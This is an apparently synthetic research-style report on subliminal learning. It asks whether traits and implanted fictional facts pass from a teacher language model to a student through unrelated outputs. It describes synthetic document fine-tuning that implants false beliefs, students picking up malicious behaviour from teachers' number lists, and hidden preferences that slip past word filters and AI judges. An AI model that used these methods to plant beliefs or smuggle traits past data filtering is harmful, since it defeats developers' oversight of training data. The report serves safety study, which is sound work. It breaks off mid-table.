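# Testing whether implanted fictional facts pass from teacher to student through unrelated outputs

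## The question and the basic experiment

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one AI language model to another through training data unrelated to the trait. In the best-known case, a model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, a second model trains on those lists, and the second model then names the owl as its favourite animal far more often than it otherwise would. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and *Nature* published the journal version in April 2026. Researchers have since asked whether unrelated data can also transfer specific information, such as the value of a made-up constant, or a skill that the second model never had.

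A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a short number. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text (pretraining) and can then adjust them by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset (fine-tuning). The base model is the model that fine-tuning starts from. In these experiments it is usually a finished chat model, not one fresh from pretraining.

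Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In a subliminal learning experiment, both normally start as copies of the same base model. The experimenters give the teacher something extra, have it write text on some other subject, and train the student on that text alone. This text, called the carrier data, was number sequences in the original experiment and code or answers to everyday requests in others.

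Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* explains that developers routinely distil models, training a new model on an existing model's answers, because it is efficient. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) says that most leading labs also filter their training data for safety, and that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. If facts can pass through unrelated text, a developer could filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data and then reintroduce it by training on another model's harmless-looking output.

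### The number-sequence experiment

Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiment on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They made a teacher by giving the model a system prompt, an instruction placed at the start of every conversation, without changing its weights. The owl prompt begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time" and goes on to ask the model to let that love influence its answers. In a replication, they instead fine-tuned the teachers on questions about favourite animals, and the preference still passed to the students. The fine-tuned version is closer to the fact experiments, where the teacher usually learns its invented fact through synthetic document fine-tuning, which is training on many machine-written documents that treat the fact as true.

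The teacher then continued lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), who replicated the procedure on other models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give a typical request, which is to complete the sequence 378, 232, 489, 550 with more random three-digit numbers, separated by commas. Cloud and colleagues sampled 30,000 completions from each teacher and discarded every one that broke the required format, even by a single stray word. This removed between 23% and 38% of them. The researchers then drew 10,000 of the rest at random, so that every student trained on the same amount of data.

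To make the student, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the owl instruction, on the 10,000 pairs of request and answer. They also trained a control student on 10,000 completions from GPT-4.1 nano with no system prompt. The control is needed because fine-tuning on nothing but number lists disturbs a model in many ways, some of which might shift its answers about animals even if the model that generated the numbers had no owl instruction.

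Finally, the researchers asked each student for its favourite animal or tree in many wordings. The students named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, against 12% for the control student, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the journal version. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning about maths problems instead of numbers. Students learned to give harmful answers from number lists written by teachers that gave malicious answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations such as 666.

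Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested in *Scientific American* that the numbers might hint at owls in some way the filter missed. Cloud and colleagues looked for such hints by reading examples and by asking language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably detected the trait. Stronger evidence against hidden hints comes from changing the student. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not pass the trait to a student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, although an ordinary hint should work on any capable model. Transfer did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

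The shared-base condition also narrows the concern about filtering, because a model pretrained from scratch on filtered text does not share its weights with an unfiltered teacher. The risk is greater when the teacher and student start from the same base model and the teacher acquires the knowledge later by fine-tuning.

The effect is real but depends on the animal and the training method. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model's weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 9% to 50% at the most effective add-on size, but did not rise at the smallest sizes and hardly rose at the largest. They found no effect for dolphins at any size, and when they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared for every animal.

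### Why a preference is a weak test

The control student named the favourite animal or tree 12% of the time, although it never had a biased teacher. GPT-4.1 nano already contained plenty of information about owls and had some tendency to pick them. When a reader reran the owl experiment and asked for a favourite animal in one lowercase word, the untrained model gave "owl" a probability of 66%, and the student gave it 93%. With that wording, the training only reinforced what was already the most likely answer.

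In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues changed a model's favourite animal without any training. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a system prompt declaring a love of the number 23, and the probability that it named "cat" as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Their explanation is that a model has far more tokens than internal dimensions in which to represent them, so some unrelated tokens become entangled, and raising the probability of one raises the other. Entanglement is probably not the whole explanation of subliminal learning, because keeping unlikely tokens out of the carrier data only reduced the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano from 60% to about 28%. But the cat result shows that a model can switch to a new favourite without receiving any information about the animal.

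A student may not pick up whether its teacher liked or hated something. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, made some teachers love cats and others hate them, then trained students on each teacher's numbers. Asked which animal they love, students of the cat-lovers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-haters in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude did carry over for the colour crimson, at 65% for students of crimson-lovers and 3% for students of crimson-haters, so the result depends on the trait. Still, a test that asked only about favourite animals would have counted the cat-hating teacher's attitude as passed on, when its students had mostly become more likely to say "cat".

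There is also evidence that a trait passes to the student only if the base model already represents it strongly enough. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behaviour towards a trait when added to its internal activations. They extracted such a vector for each of 16 animals and added it to the untrained model. The animals for which this worked well tended to be the ones that later passed to the student through numbers (a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect, and none of the four passed to the student. If this account is right, the student in the original experiment moved along a direction the model already had, and the experiment is weak evidence on whether a student could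 learn something new.

### Dispositions, skills and facts

A disposition is a general tendency of a model, such as a favourite animal, a flattering tone or a habit of answering in French. A short instruction can usually bring it out in the base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Owls* that the traits in earlier transfer studies were dispositions, and they looked for something that no instruction could bring out.

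Dubiński and colleagues settled on skills. A skill is an ability to turn new inputs into correct outputs, and a student might acquire part of one. Counting the letters in a phrase is a skill, but language models can already do that a little. To get a skill that the base model could not have, they generated a small neural network with random weights and taught a teacher to predict its outputs. Nobody had written about that network, so pretraining could not have covered it.

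A fact links a specific cue to a specific answer. An implanted fact is one that researchers invent and train the teacher to hold, so the base model cannot already contain it. For example, the teacher might be trained to hold that a fictional explorer reached a fictional island in 1783. The student cannot work out this date from general competence, so unless it guesses luckily, it will give the right date only if the fact has passed from the teacher.

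If an implanted fact has few possible answers, a student can get it right by luck or through a slight preference, without having learned the fact. For example, if the invented fact is that an imaginary country has a green flag, the student needs only a slight preference for one colour out of a dozen, so the test would repeat the owl experiment with a different question. A long fact avoids this problem. Picking one animal out of 18 takes about 4 bits of information, whereas 200 arbitrary digits take about 660, and no plausible small change to the student's existing habits will produce them.

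The carrier data is large enough to hold the fact, since ten thousand completions of up to ten three-digit numbers could in principle hold about a million bits. But nobody is encoding the fact's digits on purpose. For the fact to pass to the student, learning it has to change the teacher's choice of numbers in a way that depends on those digits, and ordinary training on the numbers has to reproduce the digits in the student.

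### The Arc Constant

Soon after the paper appeared, a commenter in its online discussion in July 2025 proposed testing whether an invented fact could be transmitted. The commenter was responding to a side result in which a small image classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits, although its training included no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's digit scores. Wondering how detailed a transmitted trait could be, the commenter suggested inventing an "Arc Constant" that starts 5.16046 and continues for a couple of hundred made-up digits. The experimenter would fine-tune a teacher until it could recite the constant reliably, have it write random sequence continuations or stories, train a student on those, and ask the student for the constant. If the student recited it correctly, that would show that complex knowledge can pass from teacher to student even when the nearest shared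 ancestor of the two models never had it.

The commenter guessed that the transfer would fail. On this view, fine-tuning pushes a model in some direction, with many side effects, and a student can infer only the rough direction from those side effects. That is enough to make the student more likely to show behaviour already built into it, but not to reproduce a string of digits, which must be exact.

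mle, the account that had posted the paper, largely agreed. There was no definite answer yet on how complex or how precise a transmitted trait could be, but a password or number sequence of arbitrary length seemed unlikely to cross. The team had already seen transfer fail for a simpler trait, a tendency to seek wealth. They had also seen it blur, with students of owl-loving teachers perhaps warming to other birds as well, which fits the idea that the student gets only an approximate direction. All of this was a prediction, made before anyone in the exchange had run the test. The paper itself gave some reason for hope, since its authors had proved that one small enough training step on any teacher output moves a student towards a teacher with the same starting point. How far it moves, and whether far enough to recite anything, the proof leaves open.

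In their reply, the team warned against using number sequences to pass on a numerical constant, because the teacher might write the constant into them and the student would then learn it directly from the text. They also said they had drawn out traits more successfully when the test question resembled the training data. With Qwen2.5-7B, they had put a few numbers before the question about animals.

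The commenter picked up on the word "password" and suggested a passphrase. Unlike a plain recital test, this lets an experimenter measure the probability that the student assigns to the correct phrase. A student that never produces the phrase might still assign it a measurably higher probability than a control student does.

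## Implanting fictional facts in the teacher

The Arc Constant proposal's first step was to fine-tune the teacher until it recited the constant reliably, but the proposal gave little detail on how. Researchers now usually implant invented facts with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on machine-written documents that take the fact for granted. In work at Anthropic, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) described the pipeline in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) then varied its parts in *Believe It or Not* and tested how firmly models held the facts. Neither group was studying transfer between models, so the pipeline needs some adjustment for a teacher.

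### From an invented world to a training corpus

The experimenter starts with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true. Slocum and colleagues used one for the false claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. It included a discoverer, an analysis of 14 million trades, a brain-imaging study and a hedge fund whose predictions had improved. The detail makes the claim more believable and settles questions that a bare statement leaves open. For example, a universe context in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance can specify whether the Earth's year has a different length.

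A language model then extracts a handful of key facts from the description. For each fact, it lists the kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles, textbook passages or academic papers. It turns each kind into several specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea. Finally, a model criticises and rewrites every document, mainly to remove contradictions with the universe context. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, add variety by also combining the document types with six registers, three lengths and four ways of treating the fact, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. Their editing pass deletes placeholders, hedging and any allusion to the truth.

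As in pretraining, the model learns to predict each token of a document, with no user asking a question. Slocum and colleagues usually trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta, on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens per fact. Writing them with Claude 3.5 Haiku cost about $80. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents per fact for their ordinary SDF models. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, report good results from about 9,600 longer documents, also totalling about 20 million tokens.

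Slocum and colleagues added two things to the plain recipe. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web documents, and they opened each synthetic document with a short fixed tag that the model saw but did not have to predict. Both additions stop the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations, and both are awkward choices for a teacher, as explained below.

Like most of the transfer experiments, this work used LoRA. At rank 64, one pass over the documents was enough. Rank 1, the smallest possible, did much worse after one pass but implanted the fact strongly after ten. If a company offers fine-tuning only on conversations, synthetic chats can replace the documents. Slocum and colleagues found that chats worked as well as documents, provided the model trained on the user's turns as well as the assistant's. They implanted facts in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family this way, which is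 useful because the original owl experiment used GPT-4.1 nano.

### What makes the documents work

Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities of the training documents help a model learn an implanted fact. They started with a deliberately poor set, with vague claims, contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and asked Claude to repair one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context, and making them restate the fact clearly and directly, produced large gains. Making them more realistic helped much less. Swapping fictional experts for famous ones, or removing every expert and institution, made no difference.

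A correction to the earlier work supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues had reported that the revision pass greatly strengthened belief. In June 2025 they disclosed that a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts. The drafts sometimes contradicted that context, and revision had been removing the contradictions. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly.

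Even an explicit warning does little to prevent implantation. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. Belief fell for the most absurd facts but hardly at all for the others. Training on chats whose system prompt told the model to pretend the facts were true did prevent implantation. Without that prompt, the model answered as if it had never seen the facts. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Experimenters should therefore check a teacher's recall in a plain conversation, because a teacher that holds the fact only when told to pretend may write its number sequences just as the base model would.

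Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them, down to a single prompt that produced only paraphrases of the universe context. More variety barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but made its answers much better when it had to reason from the fact. A transfer test mainly measures recall, so paraphrases might be enough. However, it's unclear whether a fact the teacher can only recite would affect its unrelated output as much as one it also uses in reasoning, and a varied corpus seems safer.

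Models typically came to believe a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible facts, the experimenters could use far fewer distinct documents and repeat them. Repetition worked less well for an implausible fact, that human reviewers always skip code marked with an "ignore" comment. When the experimenters repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 once, the share of open-ended answers consistent with that fact dropped from 80% to 50%.

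Machine-written documents are also less varied than they look. Højmark and Scheurer found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in their synthetic data. They fixed this by giving the generator a list of overused names and phrases to avoid and putting randomly generated names into its prompt. Such repetition is a problem for a transfer test because one language model may guess a name or detail that another produces by default.

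### How firmly the fact takes

Wang and colleagues use "belief" loosely, to mean that a model behaves consistently with a fact in a wide range of contexts. Slocum and colleagues divide what they call belief depth into three parts: whether the model uses the fact in related reasoning, whether the fact survives challenge, and whether the model represents it internally the way it represents things learned in pretraining.

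Their standard example is the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model uses the fact in related reasoning, they ask it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hard the ovens run. To test whether the model keeps the belief when challenged, they tell it that it has just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, or they have a second model argue against the fact over four turns. They also let Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It switched between accepting and rejecting the fact partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

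The internal test uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and sorts statements into true and false. After SDF, a probe trained on general knowledge mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. For a stricter test, the experimenters implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on these and 20 facts they had not implanted, each time leaving out the fact being tested. This probe identified most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones.

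| Kind of false fact | Example | How it took under SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | The stricter probe missed all of them |
| Altered event from before that date | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | The stricter probe missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually survived challenge, but the stricter probe caught it |
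| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and the stricter probe caught it |

Implanting works worst for facts that contradict basic knowledge, and the results are inconsistent. A model trained on the gravity claim used the cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the untrained model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question partly predicted how well a fact could be implanted, accounting for about 60% of the variation in most of their measures of belief. The model's own rating of the fact's plausibility predicted much less.

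Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two methods of installing a fact that take fewer resources. The first puts the fact in the system prompt. They had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and kept the best. Prompted models used the facts in related reasoning about as well as SDF models did, but often abandoned them when challenged. The second method, AlphaEdit, edits the weights directly. It finds the model's internal representation of a subject and ties it to a new object, so that the model names Rome as the capital of France. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly every test. A detailed invented story is hard to split into pairs of subject and object, and longer phrases make the representations that the method relies on less distinct. Giving it many more rewordings of each claim did not help.

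This comparison slightly overstates SDF's advantage for a transfer test. AlphaEdit was designed to edit short links between a subject and an object, which a transfer test can use, and the teacher does not need to defend its fact when challenged. Still, SDF changes the weights through ordinary gradient training, as the student's training will, and experimenters already know how to check that it has worked.

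### Facts supplied in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for each fact or set of facts. In 2026 Sutradhar and Roger published prompt-conditioned SDF, which avoids this. They train a single model on documents about many false facts. Before each document, a system prompt states the relevant fact inside a special tag, and the model trains only on the document. The model learns to write as though whatever the tag contains were true. Experimenters can then put a new fact in the tag and use the model as a normal chat assistant.

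A response counts as showing belief only if it follows the fact and never cites the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Adding documents about the same facts helped less than adding facts. In a small run with 40 facts, the rate was 0.21 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500.

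Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the model's middle layers into the words they point towards. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced while the model discussed the tagged fact. These words surfaced clearly in the original model, but in the trained model a tagged false fact looked much like a true one. This evidence is useful because the behavioural scores are open to some doubt. The experimenters later added reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the tag, which trains directly on part of what the belief rate measures.

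The method could produce teachers for transfer tests with little training, because an experimenter would need to fine-tune only one model. Each teacher would be that model with a different fact in its tag, and each student would start from the same model with an empty tag. This keeps the shared starting point that subliminal learning seems to need. However, the model abandoned implanted beliefs under repeated contradiction more often than with ordinary SDF. Belief was also weaker for events after the training data ended, where the model has no prior knowledge and tends to attribute the information to the prompt. Facts about invented people would probably have the same problem. The fact would also be in the teacher's prompt, not its weights. That was true of the owl instruction too, but if the fact didn't transfer, the experimenter would have learned little about whether knowledge stored in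 a teacher's weights can.

### Choosing facts for a transfer test

The facts in the published SDF work are mostly poor choices for a transfer test because the researchers wanted to overwrite existing knowledge. For example, the base model already knows roughly what temperature to bake a cake at. A student that gave 450°F slightly more often might have learned the implanted fact, or might only have become less sure of the right answer. A transfer test should use facts about things the base model knows nothing about, so that a change in the student's answers can't come from weakened prior knowledge.

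A base model can sometimes guess an invented fact without being taught it. Wang and colleagues asked questions with four options and found that untrained models did better than the 25% expected by chance, since the wording or context sometimes gave the answer away. The untrained model also sometimes scored high on events after the training cutoff. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so the false version, in which nothing remarkable happened, was more plausible. A language model asked to make up a fact will also tend to choose plausible details. Drawing each answer from a fixed pool with a random number generator, so that every answer is equally likely, avoids this problem. The student then can't beat chance by relying on the base model's guesses.

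Each teacher should also hold several facts, because a student's success across many unrelated questions is hard to explain by luck, and because a single training run then yields many separate tests. No answer should be able to appear in the carrier data. If the carrier is number sequences, the answers must not contain digits, because the teacher might write them down, as the original team noted about the Arc Constant. If the carrier is code, city names are also a risk, since time-zone settings contain strings such as "Europe/Paris".

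The rest of this report uses one running example that meets these conditions. An experimenter invents 100 people and assigns each one a home city, drawn independently and uniformly at random from a list of 16 real cities. Each assignment carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, so all 100 carry 400 bits. A student that has learned none of the assignments should name the right city for about one person in 16, or about six of the 100. The draws have to be independent for the total to be exactly 400 bits. If the experimenter required every city to get six or seven people, earlier assignments would give some information about later ones, and the total would fall to about 372 bits.

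Real cities are better than invented ones because the student can already produce the cities' names, so it only has to learn which city goes with which person. The people's names should come from random combinations of first names and surnames, not from a language model, and the experimenter should check that the base model has no information about anyone with that name. Some names will still suggest a place, and a model may well answer Rome for an Italian-sounding name. This does no harm because the cities are assigned at random, so such a guess is right only one time in 16.

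The documents could be local news stories, staff directories, alumni newsletters and wedding announcements. Based on what Slocum and colleagues found, each should state the person's city plainly and none should place that person anywhere else. The generator should also leave out postcodes, dates and telephone numbers, so that the teacher does not associate particular digits with the invented people before it writes number sequences.

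A corpus of 40,000 documents would give each person 400 of them, or about 200,000 tokens. This is well below the 2,000 documents at which belief in a single fact began to appear, but those facts were whole stories that often had to displace existing knowledge, whereas a link between an unknown person and a city contradicts nothing. There is some precedent for teaching one model many facts at once, since Slocum and colleagues implanted 40 in Llama 3.1 8B for their stricter probe. To check whether 400 documents per person are enough, the experimenter should ask the teacher about all 100 people, in wording that the documents did not use, before it writes any carrier data. A teacher that knows only 60 of the cities has at most 240 bits to pass on, and a weak result in its students would be hard to interpret.

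### The traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on thousands of documents about one subject changes more than its knowledge of that subject. Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that the drug Relyvrio had done well in trials, and models trained with the plain recipe could then mention the drug when answering largely unrelated questions. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, models often stated the implanted fact, probably because the synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does.

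Fine-tuning leaves a detectable change in a model's activations even when the model never mentions the subject it was trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of ordinary web texts, then averaged the difference over 10,000 texts. They translated this average difference into words, and between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic. When they added the difference back to the fine-tuned model, it answered unrelated requests with text resembling its training documents.

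To check that they were not overinterpreting the results, the researchers gave them to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out the subject of each model's training. Of the 33 models, 20 had implanted false facts. The agent could also ask each model five questions, and it identified the general topic for 91% of the models. Without the activation differences, it identified the topic for only 39%, even with 50 questions. It was worse at specific details, earning one of the two highest grades for only 30% of the models even with the differences. Unrelated text therefore mainly reveals the topic of training, and much less often the particular facts.

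One of the 33 models was a student from the original subliminal learning project that had acquired a love of cats by training on number sequences. On ordinary web text, its activation difference pointed to "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", and the agent identified the preference without asking the model anything. So a readable trace of a topic can appear in a student whose training data never mentioned it. Similarly, the student of a teacher that knows the 100 invented people might start to talk more about people's home towns, or name some of the 16 cities more often, without having learned where any of them lives. This is a strong reason to use many people and assign them to cities at random. A student with only a general bias towards the topic would not know which person belongs to which city, and so could not give many correct answers.

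Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Because every training document is about the same subject, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring that subject. When they replaced activations along the trace's direction with the original model's, predictions on the synthetic documents got worse. Predictions on ordinary web text got better in two of three models, and the result for the third was unclear. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

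If the trace comes from overfitting to a single topic, adding other material should weaken it, and it does. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added web documents in ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. Adding just 4,000 web documents, the smallest ratio, shrank the trace considerably. At 1:1, no agent could on average identify more than the general topic. At 1:2, the text the models wrote with the difference added back was hardly closer to the training documents than their normal output.

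How much belief in the implanted fact weakened depended on the model. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the level of an untrained model at the smallest ratio, but belief in the fact weakened too. Belief weakened much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. When Slocum and colleagues mixed in web text one to one and added their masked tag with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, mentions of the fact in unrelated answers fell sharply with little loss of belief. Training on fewer synthetic documents also shrinks the trace, but it weakens belief.

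A smaller trace may not be better for a teacher. Højmark and Scheurer dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web text, because their models could answer direct questions about a fact and still ignore it when it mattered in a task. Leaving both out makes the fact more active in all contexts, which may give it the best chance of affecting the numbers a teacher writes. But it also makes the teacher more likely to mention the invented people explicitly. Plain SDF can also damage a model's ability to stop. Højmark and Scheurer found that 2% to 10% of responses from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trailed off into random tokens or text resembling a pretraining document. A teacher that did this at the end of a list of numbers could write part of a news story about one of the 100 people, so the carrier data needs strict filtering.

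Adding web text and the tag reduces these risks, but it might also remove whatever influence the facts had on unrelated output. The tag in particular trains the model to raise the subject only when the tag is present. We can't know in advance which effect is larger, so it makes sense to train one teacher with these additions and one without, on the same 100 assignments, and check that both recall the cities equally well. Any difference between their students would then come from how active the facts are in the teacher, not from how well it learned them.

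## Producing outputs that say nothing about the facts

Once the teacher can recall where the 100 invented people live, it writes the carrier data. If that text pairs a person with their city, the student can learn the fact directly from the text, and the experiment no longer tests subliminal learning. The experimenter therefore needs a kind of text that cannot state the fact but still leaves the teacher enough free choices for its training to influence. Every rule that restricts what the teacher may write removes some of those choices.

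### Choosing a carrier

A filter can list either what it permits or what it forbids. Listing what it permits is much safer because the experimenter then knows everything the data can contain, but this only works for very simple carriers. With ordinary prose, the experimenter can only list what is forbidden, and has to think of everything on that list in advance. The table applies this to the running example, where the student must not be able to read that a particular person lives in, say, Lisbon.

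| Carrier | What a rule can enforce | Where the fact could slip in |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | Up to ten integers from 0 to 999 and one kind of separator | Numbers associated with places, such as dialling codes |
| Word lists | Only letters, commas and spaces | City names, landmarks, people's names |
| Code | Valid syntax | Variable names, comments, sample records |
| Paraphrases of supplied sentences | The same meaning as the original | Added details, suggestive synonyms |
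| Answers to everyday requests | No banned words | Examples, anecdotes, a general drift towards towns and travel |

Numbers can be associated with particular topics. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, point out that a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Similarly, a teacher trained on stories about New Yorkers might write 212, a Manhattan area code, more often. That might make a student favour New York in general, but a list of numbers can't name any of the 100 people without a deliberate code.

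Dubiński and colleagues chose outputs that could not express the answer. To transfer a skill that involved only numbers, they used word lists and everyday answers with every digit removed. To transfer a habit of answering in French whenever a question contained a female name, they used number sequences. By the same reasoning, number sequences would be a better choice than word lists for facts about invented people and their home cities, because word lists could contain the names.

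Code has to follow a syntax, but programmers choose the names, comments and strings freely. They also often fill test data with made-up customers, each with a name and a city, which is the same form as the implanted facts. An experimenter could delete the comments, replace every string with a placeholder and rename the variables v1, v2 and so on. The result would be nearly as clean as a list of numbers, but it would contain fewer of the teacher's choices.

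Paraphrasing lets the experimenter fix the meaning and leave only the wording to the teacher. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, gave GPT-4.1 nano 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals and told it to restate each one faithfully. A second model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for how well it kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. Students trained on paraphrases from a teacher with a preference for dolphins named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

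When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the gain was still 18 points. If favourable hints in the text explained the effect, insults should have weakened it. This evidence is somewhat limited, because students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults didn't like dolphins any less, so the content seems to have had little influence in either direction. For a fact test, paraphrasing is a reasonable second choice after numbers, if the source sentences don't mention people or places.

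Answers to everyday requests are the most realistic outputs to test, since developers distil models on them, but they are also the hardest to clean. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a fondness for subjects such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism and had them answer ordinary instructions. They removed every answer that a set of word rules or a language-model judge linked to the subject. The fondness still passed to students, including students from other model families.

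### Filtering the text

Format rules come first because they take little compute and require no judgement. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, accept a completion only if it opens with integers from 0 to 999 joined by a single kind of separator. They cut the list after the tenth number, and they reject a shorter list if anything except a full stop follows it. These rules also remove any news story about one of the invented people that the teacher writes after its numbers.

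Any carrier that contains words needs a list of banned words, and the list grows quickly. Tang and colleagues also ran experiments in which the student wrote continuations of web text while the teacher supplied only probabilities. They rejected any web document whose opening contained one of 238 words, which covered 98 animals and some related terms, such as "den" and "hibernate" for bears. This removed 13.5% of the documents. They then screened the continuations with a longer set of rules, which for bears included "grizzly", "kodiak" and "teddy".

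Cloud and colleagues' filter for code dropped any completion that contained the animal's name, but in prose this would drop completions with words such as "category" and "scatter", which contain "cat". Matching only whole words would miss "bearish", which the model writes as the token for "bear" followed by a suffix. Tang and colleagues therefore matched whole words and also checked for longer words that contain the animal's token.

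For the running example, the list would include the 16 cities, their countries, the matching adjectives, well-known landmarks and airports, and the invented people's first names and surnames. If any of these names were also ordinary words, such as Grace or Mark, the filter would remove a lot of harmless text, so it is better to avoid them.

Filters also remove more text from some models than from others. Tang and colleagues' filter removed about 25% of the continuations written by students of animal-loving teachers, but only about 4% of those written by control students. The experimenter should apply the same filter to the control data and then give both datasets the same number of rows, so that the control student doesn't train on more text.

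A language-model judge then reads each row for references that a word list would miss. Cloud and colleagues used one as a second filter on code. Tang and colleagues reused their prompt, which covers "any reference, however subtle" to the animal, but only to audit the text that had passed the word screen. The judge flagged 0.29% of that text from students of animal-loving teachers and 0.09% from control students, a difference within the margin that Tang and colleagues had set in advance.

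A judge can also miss most of the problem. In the phantom transfer experiments, the judge was told the target subject and instructed to flag even subtle signals. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, searched the Catholicism data that had passed this judge for words that suggest the religion without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment". About one row in 200 contained such a word. A stronger model given the same judging instructions rejected about half of the sampled rows with a listed word, against 2% of the others. The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends on how good the judge is. A second judge gives a rough error rate for the first. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the second judge rejected about 2% of the unrelated paraphrases that the first had accepted.

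The last filter applies to the requests. If a request asks for a short biography of a fictional woman, the teacher is likely to use what it learned about invented people, and a banned-word list will catch only the obvious cases. In their letter-counting experiment, Dubiński and colleagues removed both requests and answers containing words related to counting letters or spelling. For the running example, the experimenter should drop requests about people, places, travel and addresses, and any that invite stories with named characters. The control model should then answer the same requests, as it did in the letter-counting experiment, so that the two datasets differ only in which model wrote the answers.

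Dubiński and colleagues used a different kind of filter to strengthen the signal for the French habit. They calculated how much more likely each number list was under the teacher than under the base model, and kept the half with the largest difference. This is sensible for numbers but would be risky for prose, because the rows most typical of the teacher are also the most likely to touch on what it learned.

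### Filtering the teacher's probabilities

In logit distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the next token, so cleaning the text is not enough. Suppose the teacher is answering a request for weekend ideas and has written "You could take a walk in". The tokens it considers next might be these:

| Next token | Teacher's probability | After masking and renormalising |
|---|---|---|
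| the | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| a | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| your | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Lisbon | 0.15 | removed |
| Oslo | 0.05 | removed |

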